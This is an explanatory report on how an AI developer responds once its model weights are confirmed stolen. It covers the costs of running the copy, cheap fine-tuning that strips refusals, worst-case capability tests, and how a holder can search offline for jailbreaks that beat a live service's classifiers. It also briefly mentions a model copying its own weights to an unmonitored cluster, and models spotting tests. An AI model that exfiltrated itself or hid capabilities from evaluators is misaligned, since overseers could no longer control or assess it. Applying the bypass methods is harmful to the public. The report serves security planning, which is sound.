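# What an AI developer does after its model weights are confirmed stolen

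## What changes when a theft is confirmed

A trained large language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model answers well. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on machines they control and sell access over the internet, so customers can use the models without receiving the weights. These are called closed models. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and those models are called open-weight.

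Someone who steals a closed model's weights can run the model without its developer. The developer cannot cut that person off, see what they ask or correct their copy. It can still assess what the new holder can now do, repair protections that relied on secrecy, warn others and look for the copy. No developer of a leading closed model had publicly confirmed such a theft by early December 2026, so most evidence about this work comes from related cases, including leaks of smaller models, tests on open-weight models and thefts of hacking tools.

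### Why nobody can recall a copy

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI (the most advanced models of their time), describes a trained model's weights as a single computer file in the lab. A 2024 study of weight security by RAND, an American research institute, put the size of frontier models in the terabytes, which makes an unauthorised transfer easier to spot. After the transfer, the file's size gives the defender little help. A copy has exactly the same numbers as the original, the numbers do not wear out, and nothing in them checks whether the user has a licence.

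According to RAND, a thief still needs computing power for inference (running the finished model) and the architecture (the structure of the network before training), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. Both cost far less than training the original model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). At that rate, the GPT-4 training bill would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures are from 2024, and today's largest models may well cost more to run, but inference would still cost far less than training even if the estimates changed considerably. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that a thief also skips the research behind the model. A passage quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness*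 (2024), a study of how the US government would respond to AI emergencies, limits the saving to some cases.

Recalling stolen weights fails because neither a police seizure nor a court-ordered deletion can show that no other copy exists. Once a theft is confirmed, the developer therefore has to assume that the model's capabilities are available to people it cannot monitor or stop. The only remaining constraint is computing power. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, noted in its study of openly released weights that large models in heavy use tend to run in commercial data centres. The developer can send takedown requests to the operators of those data centres, but a holder who owns enough chips or uses the model sparingly can run it elsewhere.

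### The tools that stop working

Developers have some practice at withdrawing models. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay within 16 hours over toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, assembled the options into a toolkit for developers who discover a danger after release. A developer can:

- block particular users, or admit only approved ones;
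- limit how often people may use the model;
- restrict features, for instance by filtering outputs or shortening the text the model can take in at once;
- forbid certain uses, such as high-stakes applications;
- shut the model down, which can go as far as destroying it.

The measures a developer normally uses to control its model don't affect a stolen copy. The thief doesn't need an account that the developer could block or limit. Filters run on the developer's servers and aren't part of the weights, so the stolen copy runs without them. Retraining the model to remove a dangerous skill changes only the developer's copy. If the developer destroyed its own weights, the thief would be the only one running the model, and the developer would lose its best way to find out what the thief can do with it.

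O'Brien and colleagues limit their toolkit to models whose developer, or another upstream party, keeps control over access. One of their invented cases does include a leak, in which Company B's weights get out. People use the leaked model to devise prompt injections (inputs written to override a model's instructions) that beat the filters on a stronger model hosted by Company C. Company C cannot patch fast enough and withdraws its model from everyone. It considers keeping access open for a few trusted customers but decides against it, because the leaked model might help attackers break into their accounts. Later it gets a copy of the leaked model, trains its detection systems against it, and restores access to its own model. The toolkit therefore works for Company C, whose own weights did not leak.

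The scenario doesn't describe Company B's own response. RAND, whose study is about prevention, says that planning for harm after a model is stolen is important but outside the study's scope.

### What else may have gone

An intruder who reached the weights could probably have taken other valuable material. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he calls hastily written, Dave Banerjee guesses that such a thief also has many of the developer's algorithmic secrets. The developer needs an inventory of what was taken, because each item changes some later step.

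The tokenizer and the serving code affect how soon whoever holds the weights can use them. The tokenizer converts text into the numbers a model reads, and converts the model's output back into text. Not having it is a small obstacle, since some developers publish theirs. Serving code, which splits a model across many chips and runs it quickly, is more useful to a thief, who would otherwise have to write or adapt a replacement.

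An attacker who also steals the developer's classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for harmful content, can use them against the live service. The attacker can test thousands of phrasings offline and send only the ones that pass. The classifiers are useless to someone running the stolen model in private. System prompts, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of each conversation, reveal less, and the developer can rewrite them quickly.

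Credentials are the most urgent item on the inventory, because a stolen password or key works until someone revokes it. They are also the only item that the developer can make completely worthless to the thief. In March 2026, attackers stole an access key from METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, and over three weeks used about $600,000 of credits that a developer had given METR. SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) attributes the slow detection to METR's usually heavy usage and the lack of a spending limit on the key.

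Intermediate checkpoints are snapshots of the weights that developers save during training. Anyone who has a snapshot from before safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, does not need to remove those refusals. The snapshot may also lack any identifying mark that the developer added late in training, which would make the copy harder to recognise.

Know-how is the hardest loss to account for. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* treats it separately from weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and some of it can be passed on in a brief talk or a glimpse of a screen. A developer can sometimes prove that a file was taken, but the theft of an idea is harder to prove.

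### Confirmed, suspected, or something else

A theft counts as confirmed here when the developer has good evidence that someone outside its control holds a usable copy of the weights. The evidence might be transfer records that match the size of the files, a recovered copy, a warning from an intelligence agency, or a sample that the thief sends as proof. Weights are normally stored in many separate pieces, and a thief who has only half of them, or has encrypted files without the key, may be unable to run the model.

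Developers more often suspect a theft than confirm one. In METR's other incident of 2026, outsiders were probing its public systems with automated tools in May while a database query function, left open by mistake, exposed unpublished evaluation data. METR found no evidence that anyone had used the opening. A developer whose weights were exposed in the same way would know that people were looking for a way in, but not whether anyone had succeeded, and a skilled intruder may have deleted the records that would show it. At that stage, it makes sense to take easy, reversible steps, such as changing credentials and preserving logs. Confirmation justifies more disruptive steps, such as telling governments and competitors, rewriting safety claims, and planning on the assumption that the loss is permanent. Waiting for certainty also carries a risk, since anyone who did take the weights will be using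 them in the meantime.

Public debate easily confuses distillation with weight theft. Distillation means training one model on another's answers so that it learns to emulate the other, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The distiller never has the weights, only an imitation shaped by the questions it asked. It also needs a continuing supply of answers. The developer can close the accounts that provide them, although some distillers buy logs of other people's conversations instead. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based firms of industrial-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed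 much of China's apparent progress to capabilities "extracted" from American models. Neither the agencies' accusation nor the committee's claim establishes that anyone took weights.

### Who might be holding it

The developer's response should depend a good deal on what the holder of the stolen weights wants, which the developer will often have to guess. The holder may keep the copy secret, use or sell it, or publish it.

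Banerjee expects states to keep their thefts secret. Admitting to stealing an American frontier model would damage diplomatic relations. It would also lead the developer to tighten its security, so a thief might get only "one chance", though he wouldn't be surprised if there were many, because security is hard. And a developer could easily recognise its own model in public, for example by having trained in a hidden response to a secret phrase. He thinks the most valuable model to steal is one that the developer uses internally and hasn't released, because a lagging country could use it for its own AI research. His example is a future model that speeds up such research fivefold. If states behave this way, the lack of public cases is little evidence of how many thefts have happened. Banerjee also lists the model itself as a possible thief, which would copy its own weights to a cluster that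 nobody monitors and would also keep the theft secret.

Anyone who uses or sells the stolen copy leaves more evidence, because misuse has victims and a buyer may talk. Banerjee doubts that selling it would earn much. A thief offering the model to the public could not match the developer's prices, and while another state might pay $100 million or more, it would pay less if open-weight models were only a few months behind the frontier. The sum is a guess, but he seems right that the price depends on how far open-weight models lag.

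He thinks the thieves are unlikely to publish the weights, and that activists who believe models should be open are the most plausible ones to do it. Publication is the worst outcome for access, since everyone can then get the model. But it ends the guessing about who has the model, and it lets outside researchers examine the same copy the attackers have. A secret copy can also become public later, through a resale or a second theft, and publication can't be undone.

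### The public record

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights. There had been leaks, however. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had escaped irreversibly, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. In autumn 2026, Reuters reporter Alexandra Alper wrote that few cases of stolen weights are known, a phrase that allows for some cases but identifies none. Her story, which Reuters translated into French as *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, reported that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt to obtain their weights illegally. His request suggests he thinks the companies may know more than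 they have published.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on how well two of those companies could resist an attempt, using the five security levels from RAND's 2024 study. The study identifies 38 distinct attack methods and considers attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study. Each level has a benchmark set of protections. A laboratory at level 3 should keep out cybercrime syndicates and other groups without state backing. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to protect against states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines level 5 as security that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions.

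The newspaper's sources placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Sehjal Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying they are "not even fully" at that level. She said that going higher would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and giving fewer employees access to them, which could slow the development of models.

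The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people for its report of the rating, and Reuters could not verify the story, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, written for a small technology site. But Anthropic had acknowledged in its own risk report in August that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and that it believed no other leading developer's were either. The gap is therefore close to an admitted fact for Anthropic, while the evidence for OpenAI comes from the unnamed sources, Rosen and Anthropic's remark about the whole industry.

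### The first hours, days and weeks

No public playbook seems to exist for responding to a confirmed theft of model weights. The closest guide is ordinary incident response, which O'Brien and colleagues adapt from US government guidance into four stages of preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. After a weight theft, a developer could plausibly order its steps by asking what gets worse with delay.

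In the first hours, the security team closes the route the intruder used, revokes credentials and preserves the logs before routine deletion removes them. Cutting the intruder off at once protects whatever they haven't yet taken, but watching them a little longer may show what they have already taken. O'Brien and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand who has the authority to choose, which would likely be a standing security operations centre. The team also works out which files were taken, from which version of the model, and when. The company should make a first call to its government contacts the same day, even if it has few details, because intelligence agencies may be able to learn who holds the weights and the company usually can't.

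Over the following days, the developer tries to find out what the holder can do with the stolen weights. It tests its own copy on the assumption that the holder has removed the model's refusals, and checks whether the live service can still withstand an attacker who can practice on a duplicate. Other developers, and companies that defend likely targets, need a warning they can act on. The developer therefore holds the fuller notices until it has the first test results, but it shouldn't wait for all of them.

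Over the following weeks, the developer revises safety claims and access rules that assumed the weights were secret, strengthens the storage of its next model against the same thief, and sets up a search for the stolen copy on download sites and in commercial services. Recovery from an incident usually means repairing a system and returning it to service, but no equivalent step exists for the stolen copy. The search can wind down once anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model, because the copy then adds little to what its holder could get for free.

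## What the holder of the weights can do

Before a theft, a developer judges its model's danger partly by who can access it. After a confirmed theft, it has to treat the model's capabilities as already available to people it cannot control and assess how serious that is. The danger depends on whether the holder can run the model, how much of the safety training survives, the worst harm the model can do, and how long the copy offers capabilities that free downloadable models lack.

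The developer still has its own copy of the model, and probably far more chips than the holder. It can therefore find out most of what the holder can do with the weights by experiment, without knowing who the holder is.

### Running the copy

To run a model at a useful speed, the holder has to fit the weights into the memory of its chips. The memory needed is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) times the bytes each one takes up. A model with 1 trillion parameters at one byte each needs 1,000 GB. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 GB of memory, so the holder needs at least eight. Together they have 1,128 GB, which leaves 128 GB for the working memory of conversations.

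A model stores intermediate results for every token of a conversation so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The memory this takes depends on the architecture. A hypothetical model with 60 layers that stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per layer would need about 123 KB per token, so 128 GB would hold roughly a million tokens. That is enough for the holder to run ten conversations of 100,000 tokens at once, or a few hundred short ones. Accelerators usually come eight to a server, so one server can do all of this.

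The number of bytes per parameter changes the count. At two bytes, a common format, the same weights take up 2,000 GB and need fifteen accelerators, which in practice means two servers. A holder can also round every parameter to half a byte, at some cost in quality, and fit the weights on four. OpenAI did something like this with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, has roughly 120 billion parameters and would need about 120 GB at one byte each, yet it runs on a single 80 GB accelerator, according to Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

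The leading American developers don't publish the sizes of their closed models, so outsiders can't do this calculation for those models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is an exception among closed models, listed at about 1 trillion parameters by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. A developer whose model has been stolen knows the model's numbers and can do the calculation in minutes.

Speed depends mostly on how fast the chips can read the weights, because they must read them for every token. An H200 reads about 4.8 TB per second, so eight read about 38 TB per second. If the model used all 1,000 GB for each token, a single conversation could not run faster than 38 tokens a second. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters. At the same ratio, the trillion-parameter model would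 read about 94 GB per token, which would raise the limit to around 400 tokens a second. In practice, a single conversation runs slower than these limits, but a server can handle many conversations at once.

If the server produces 1,000 tokens a second in total and each of its eight H200s rents for $3 an hour, it costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month, and a million tokens cost $6.67. The throughput and rental price are assumptions, and rental prices vary a lot. The result is not far above RAND's 2024 estimate of under $5 per million tokens.

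Long automated tasks can cost less than that rate suggests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated cyberattacks, allowing up to 100 million tokens per run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the cost of such a run at roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight. These are advertised prices for public services. They are probably so low because the model rereads its own earlier text at every step, and providers charge little for text they have already processed. A holder's server could also avoid reprocessing that text, though someone running one machine will use it less efficiently than a company with millions of customers.

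Money is therefore a small obstacle for anyone capable of stealing the weights. The number of machines matters more, and the number needed depends on the purpose. Someone who wants help with a laboratory protocol needs few tokens. A state that wants the model to do AI research around the clock, or a group that wants to attack thousands of companies at once, may need hundreds of servers. American export controls make it harder, but not impossible, for some states to buy that many chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 accelerators between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $40,000 each, that would be 4,000 chips, enough for 500 servers like the one above.

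The holder may also need time to get the model working. Commey distinguishes the day someone obtains the weights from the day they can use them effectively. His example is Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for which the second date depends on computing power and other things the weights don't include. A thief who didn't get the serving code has the same problem. A capable group would probably solve it in weeks, since free serving software exists for most common architectures.

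Running costs fall over time too. Stanford's AI Index found that hardware costs fall by about 30% a year, and at that rate the holder's bill would halve in two years. Gomes quotes a much larger drop from the same index, which found that the price of performance at the level of GPT-3.5 (OpenAI's main model in late 2022) fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. Much of that drop probably came from smaller models reaching the same level, which doesn't help someone with a fixed set of weights.

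### What is left of the safety training

Safety training, unlike the classifiers, is part of the weights, so a stolen copy will at first refuse the same requests as the original. But the holder can undo the refusals with a small amount of further training (fine-tuning).

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, summarise several experiments on removing a model's safeguards. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for under $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues got a similar result with roughly a hundred training examples. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. According to Gomes, the same group compromised a closed model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with only ten purpose-written examples, for less than $0.20. OpenAI can detect and block customers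 who try that, but nobody can do the same for a stolen copy. Gomes also reports a 2025 AISI finding that a few dozen examples can remove safeguards within minutes.

Most of these models were small by the standards of late 2026, and further training costs more on a larger model. But the starting costs are so low that a criminal group could afford even a thousandfold increase. In August 2025 OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss-120b until it refused almost no unsafe requests, and its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, stayed about the same. AISI wrote in July 2026 that refusal training is "often easily reversible" for someone with the weights.

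AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals of hacking tasks just by asking again a few times. Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and offensive operations without objecting when AISI tested it jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. All this evidence comes from models whose weights were available to the experimenters, or from fine-tuning services. A stolen closed model may well refuse more firmly at first, but there is no obvious reason why its refusals would be harder to overcome.

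Jain and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. If that is right, a model that refuses to explain something still contains the information, so a safeguard that survives theft has to keep that information out of the model.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea on knowledge related to biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). (This is a different O'Brien from the one behind the deployment toolkit.) They built a two-stage filter for training data. The first stage let through every document with fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious words, which was more than 91% of the total. In the second stage, a small classifier decided which of the remaining documents to drop. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. They then trained several models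 of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and some on filtered data. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage.

Researchers tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model has to judge each answer separately. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not measurably decline.

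The researchers then attacked the models as a holder of the weights would, by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models largely resisted the attack. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually failed within several hundred steps. One of these, called circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics. It quickly stopped working even when the new training text had nothing to do with biology.

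This is the best evidence that a safeguard can survive a theft, but it has serious limits. The attack took 17 hours on two H200s, which would cost about $100 at the rental price assumed above. A well-funded holder can spend thousands of times as much, and nobody has shown that the filtered models would resist that. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues point out that a person with such a search tool could read the documents without the model. That seems right for plain facts, but less so when a model could combine many papers into a workable plan.

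Developers can also easily filter too weakly. OpenAI removed some hazardous biology text from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of several other biology datasets. Its researchers found no clear difference on biology tests between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model trained without the same reduction.

Filtering training data is also a poor fit for hacking skills, because a developer can hardly remove the ability to find software bugs from a model it sells to programmers. Filtering has to happen before training, so it is too late for a company to start once it discovers a theft. A company that did filter its data can count the missing knowledge as partial protection, provided it repeats the attack on its own copy of the model with a budget much larger than $100.

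### The worst case

Developers usually test a model in roughly the form customers will use. The relevant test for a stolen copy is what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals, trained it further for one dangerous purpose, and given it tools. Tests of the released version can greatly understate this. OpenAI estimates that human experts score about 20% on its set of long-form questions about biological weapons. The released version of gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model on biology, it scored higher than the experts.

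Scores measured on the public service understate the danger for other reasons. The service's classifiers may block a request before it reaches the model, and usage limits and the risk of losing an account discourage people from trying the same thing hundreds of times. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without these controls and retry as often as their computing resources allow.

The best-documented worst-case test so far is the one OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not have trained such a model from scratch. A well-resourced holder of stolen weights would fit this description fairly well. The researchers used OpenAI's best training methods to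 make the model as dangerous as they could, first in biology and then in cybersecurity.

In biology, they trained the model to answer questions while using a web browser. It improved a lot, mostly because it stopped refusing and could look things up. It was strong on written questions but still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Compared with o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, it was one point better on one in-house test and worse on the rest. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with browsing.

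In cybersecurity the extra training hardly helped. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, and its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model they tested scored 0% without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. It failed because it wasted time on slow commands, misused tools and gave up too early, among other reasons. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional puzzles would take 367 attempts per puzzle. Someone searching public code for weaknesses on their own machines could make that many attempts, but an intruder who failed hundreds of times on a live network would probably attract attention.

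OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that even this version did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

That conclusion was about one model in August 2025 and shouldn't be applied to a stolen frontier model of late 2026. AISI now uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. OpenAI used different networks, so the results aren't directly comparable, but AISI also describes the jumps it saw in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as among the largest since it began testing. Wallace and colleagues also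 left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to improve AI itself, because gpt-oss was far below the threshold. A company that has lost a frontier model can't leave it out, because a state thief may want the model for help with AI research.

The developer can start testing quickly, because companies often already have a version of each model without refusals, as OpenAI did for o3, which it used for comparison. Running the existing danger tests on that version takes days. Training it further in each dangerous field takes longer, and the developer has to choose how strong an attacker to imitate. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. It would make sense to test for at least two profiles,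 such as a small group of skilled people with a month and a small budget, and a state laboratory with a year. The developer can then tell the police whether the small group could get a dangerous result or only the state laboratory could.

Even a careful test can underestimate what a model can do. Wallace and colleagues list reasons theirs might have, including small training sets, simple tools, and the absence of knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out but an attacker could put back. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed. Removing a model's refusals doesn't stop it from recognizing a test.

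Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary hearing that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month, February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction. A developer can respond to this uncertainty before a release by strengthening safeguards, but it can't add safeguards to a stolen copy. If a test is inconclusive, the developer should therefore warn people as though the model had the ability being tested.

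### What the copy adds, and for how long

Stealing a dangerous model gains the thief little if anyone can already download an open-weight model that is just as good at the same harmful task. The stolen copy's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what is already available. Measuring this risk requires a baseline, which Zhang notes is often hard to establish.

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as harmful as possible but tested rival open-weight models as released. They acknowledge that this underestimates what the rivals could do at their worst, which makes gpt-oss appear to add more risk than it did. A developer judging a theft should give the best open-weight models the same further training as its own, or it will overstate how much the stolen model adds. Wallace and colleagues also warn against looking only at marginal risk, because a series of open releases, each slightly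 more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single one adding much.

Marginal risk also differs from person to person. Commey's paper models this by assuming that someone without a capability finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, whether by building it, stealing it or waiting for an open release. The probability that they still lack one after t years is e^(−λt). If the capability is worth q to them, getting it today leaves them better off after t years by q × e^(−λt) on average. Commey wrote this about releasing weights to everyone, but the reasoning also applies to a thief.

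For sophisticated adversaries, the formula uses an illustrative rate (λ) of 0.95 per year, which means they would get a similar model some other way in just over a year on average. After seven months, such a thief would still have about 57% of the original advantage. For an opportunist with no other route to the capability, λ is close to zero and the advantage barely fades, so the marginal risk rises sharply if the holder publishes the weights. A state that already has an equally good model gains almost nothing. The rates are assumptions, so the percentages deserve little confidence, but the formula is useful for separating how much the model helps the holder from how soon the holder would have had something similar anyway.

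A cruder measure that is easier to use for planning is the exposure window, the time between the theft and the day a comparable open-weight model is available to everyone. If thieves take a model 3 months before its release, and open-weight models catch up 4 months after release, the window is 7 months. If they take it a month after release, the window is 3 months. Because the window starts on the day of the theft, a company that discovers the theft 5 months into a 7-month window has only 2 months left in which its response can make much difference.

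Several groups have measured the length of the gap after release. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 4 months since January. The difference was 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier edition of its analysis put the average at 3 months, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

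In cybersecurity, AISI found a gap of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Three months later, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a gap of 6 to 7 months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model, so it isn't clear that the gap is still shrinking. The table applies each measurement to the model stolen 3 months before release.

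| Measurement | Covers | Gap after release | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general capability | 4 months | 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | 7 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months | 9 to 10 months |

The true gap may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on. It concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applied to Epoch's 4 months, that would make the gap nearly 8 months and the window nearly 11. The post notes that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because private testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and faulty hosting may make those models look worse than they are.

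All these figures are averages or summaries, which can mislead a developer that is worried about one dangerous capability. If open-weight models matched nine capabilities after 3 months and a tenth after 13, the average gap would be 4 months. If the tenth were the ability to break into well-defended networks, a developer that planned for 4 months would stand down 9 months too early.

Something similar seems to be happening with exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 and set a new high for open-weight models on offensive cyber tasks, but it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and couldn't complete the hardest levels of a test built on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but still significantly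 less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that the 4 to 7 months don't indicate when open-weight models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

AISI's own results also vary by task. On short exercises that each test one skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released 4 months earlier. On the long simulated attack, its nearest match was almost 7 months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and it can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or persistence on long tasks. Commey similarly argues that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding vulnerabilities but not for carrying out a whole intrusion.

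The average can also be too pessimistic. Zhang notes that on a biology test of hard-to-find practical knowledge, the best open and closed models of August 2025 all came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. A stolen model would have added very little to that skill, however far ahead it was on others.

So a developer needs a separate window for each capability that worries it, starting with the worst results from its own tests. It can test every strong new open-weight model for those capabilities, after removing the model's refusals and giving it the same further training as the stolen model, and close a window only when a model matches the stolen one. If the developer never releases the stolen model, the measured gaps don't help much, because they all run from one public release to another. A window may also stay open indefinitely, because the estimates assume that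 Chinese and other developers will keep publishing the weights of their best models, and a company that came close to the frontier could decide to stop.

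## Protecting the live service when attackers hold a copy

After a theft, the developer usually keeps selling access to the same model or a close relative of it. Someone with the stolen weights can also use their own machines to look for ways past that service's safeguards without the developer seeing the attempts.

Companies now depend on those safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If a theft makes those protections easier to bypass, the company has to repair them while customers are using the model.

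### Searching offline

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its training taught it to refuse. Finding one usually takes many tries, and attackers use each failure to decide what to change next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared several families of attack. Attacks that adapt to the model's answers or try to persuade it accounted for 94% of the confirmed jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4.8 and 97% of those of Claude Fable 5.

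On a live service, the developer can spot attackers by their failed attempts and close accounts that keep asking for forbidden things. The best-defended services seem to hold up well against attackers who can be caught this way. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) searched for "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where expert-guided searches found about ten times as many as random ones. A company with a well-defended service has more to lose from a theft, because attackers had been failing against that service.

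Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate prompt in 2,000 gets past the model's refusals, and that one in 20 of those also gets past a separate classifier. An attacker without the weights needs about 40,000 live attempts on average to find a prompt that gets past both, and the developer can see the failed attempts. An attacker with the weights can search offline for prompts that get past the refusals, and then needs only about 20 live attempts on average to find one that also gets past the classifier.

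If the thief also took the classifier, they can make all 40,000 attempts offline. These attempts use 20 million tokens, which the eight-accelerator server described earlier would produce in about five and a half hours for $133. The thief may then need to send only one request to the live service.

Counting failed attempts therefore stops working as an alarm. Twenty attempts spread over ten accounts look like ordinary users asking odd questions. The developer has to look for harmful answers that got through, for example by having a slower and stronger model reread a sample of conversations afterwards. That costs computing power and catches the problem late, but it doesn't depend on the attacker making mistakes. (Some patterns in the traffic may still give a holder away, which is a separate problem.)

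### Why a holder would bother with the service

Anyone who can run the stolen model already has what the service sells, and can remove the model's refusals with a little further training. A state laboratory with its own chips may never need to use the service. Banerjee expects states to hide their thefts, which would give them another reason to avoid it.

But most people who want a dangerous answer can't run a frontier model. At the prices assumed earlier, a server for a trillion-parameter model rents for about $17,500 a month. A jailbreak is text, so the holder can sell it, post it or give it to an ally, and whoever receives it needs only an account to use it.

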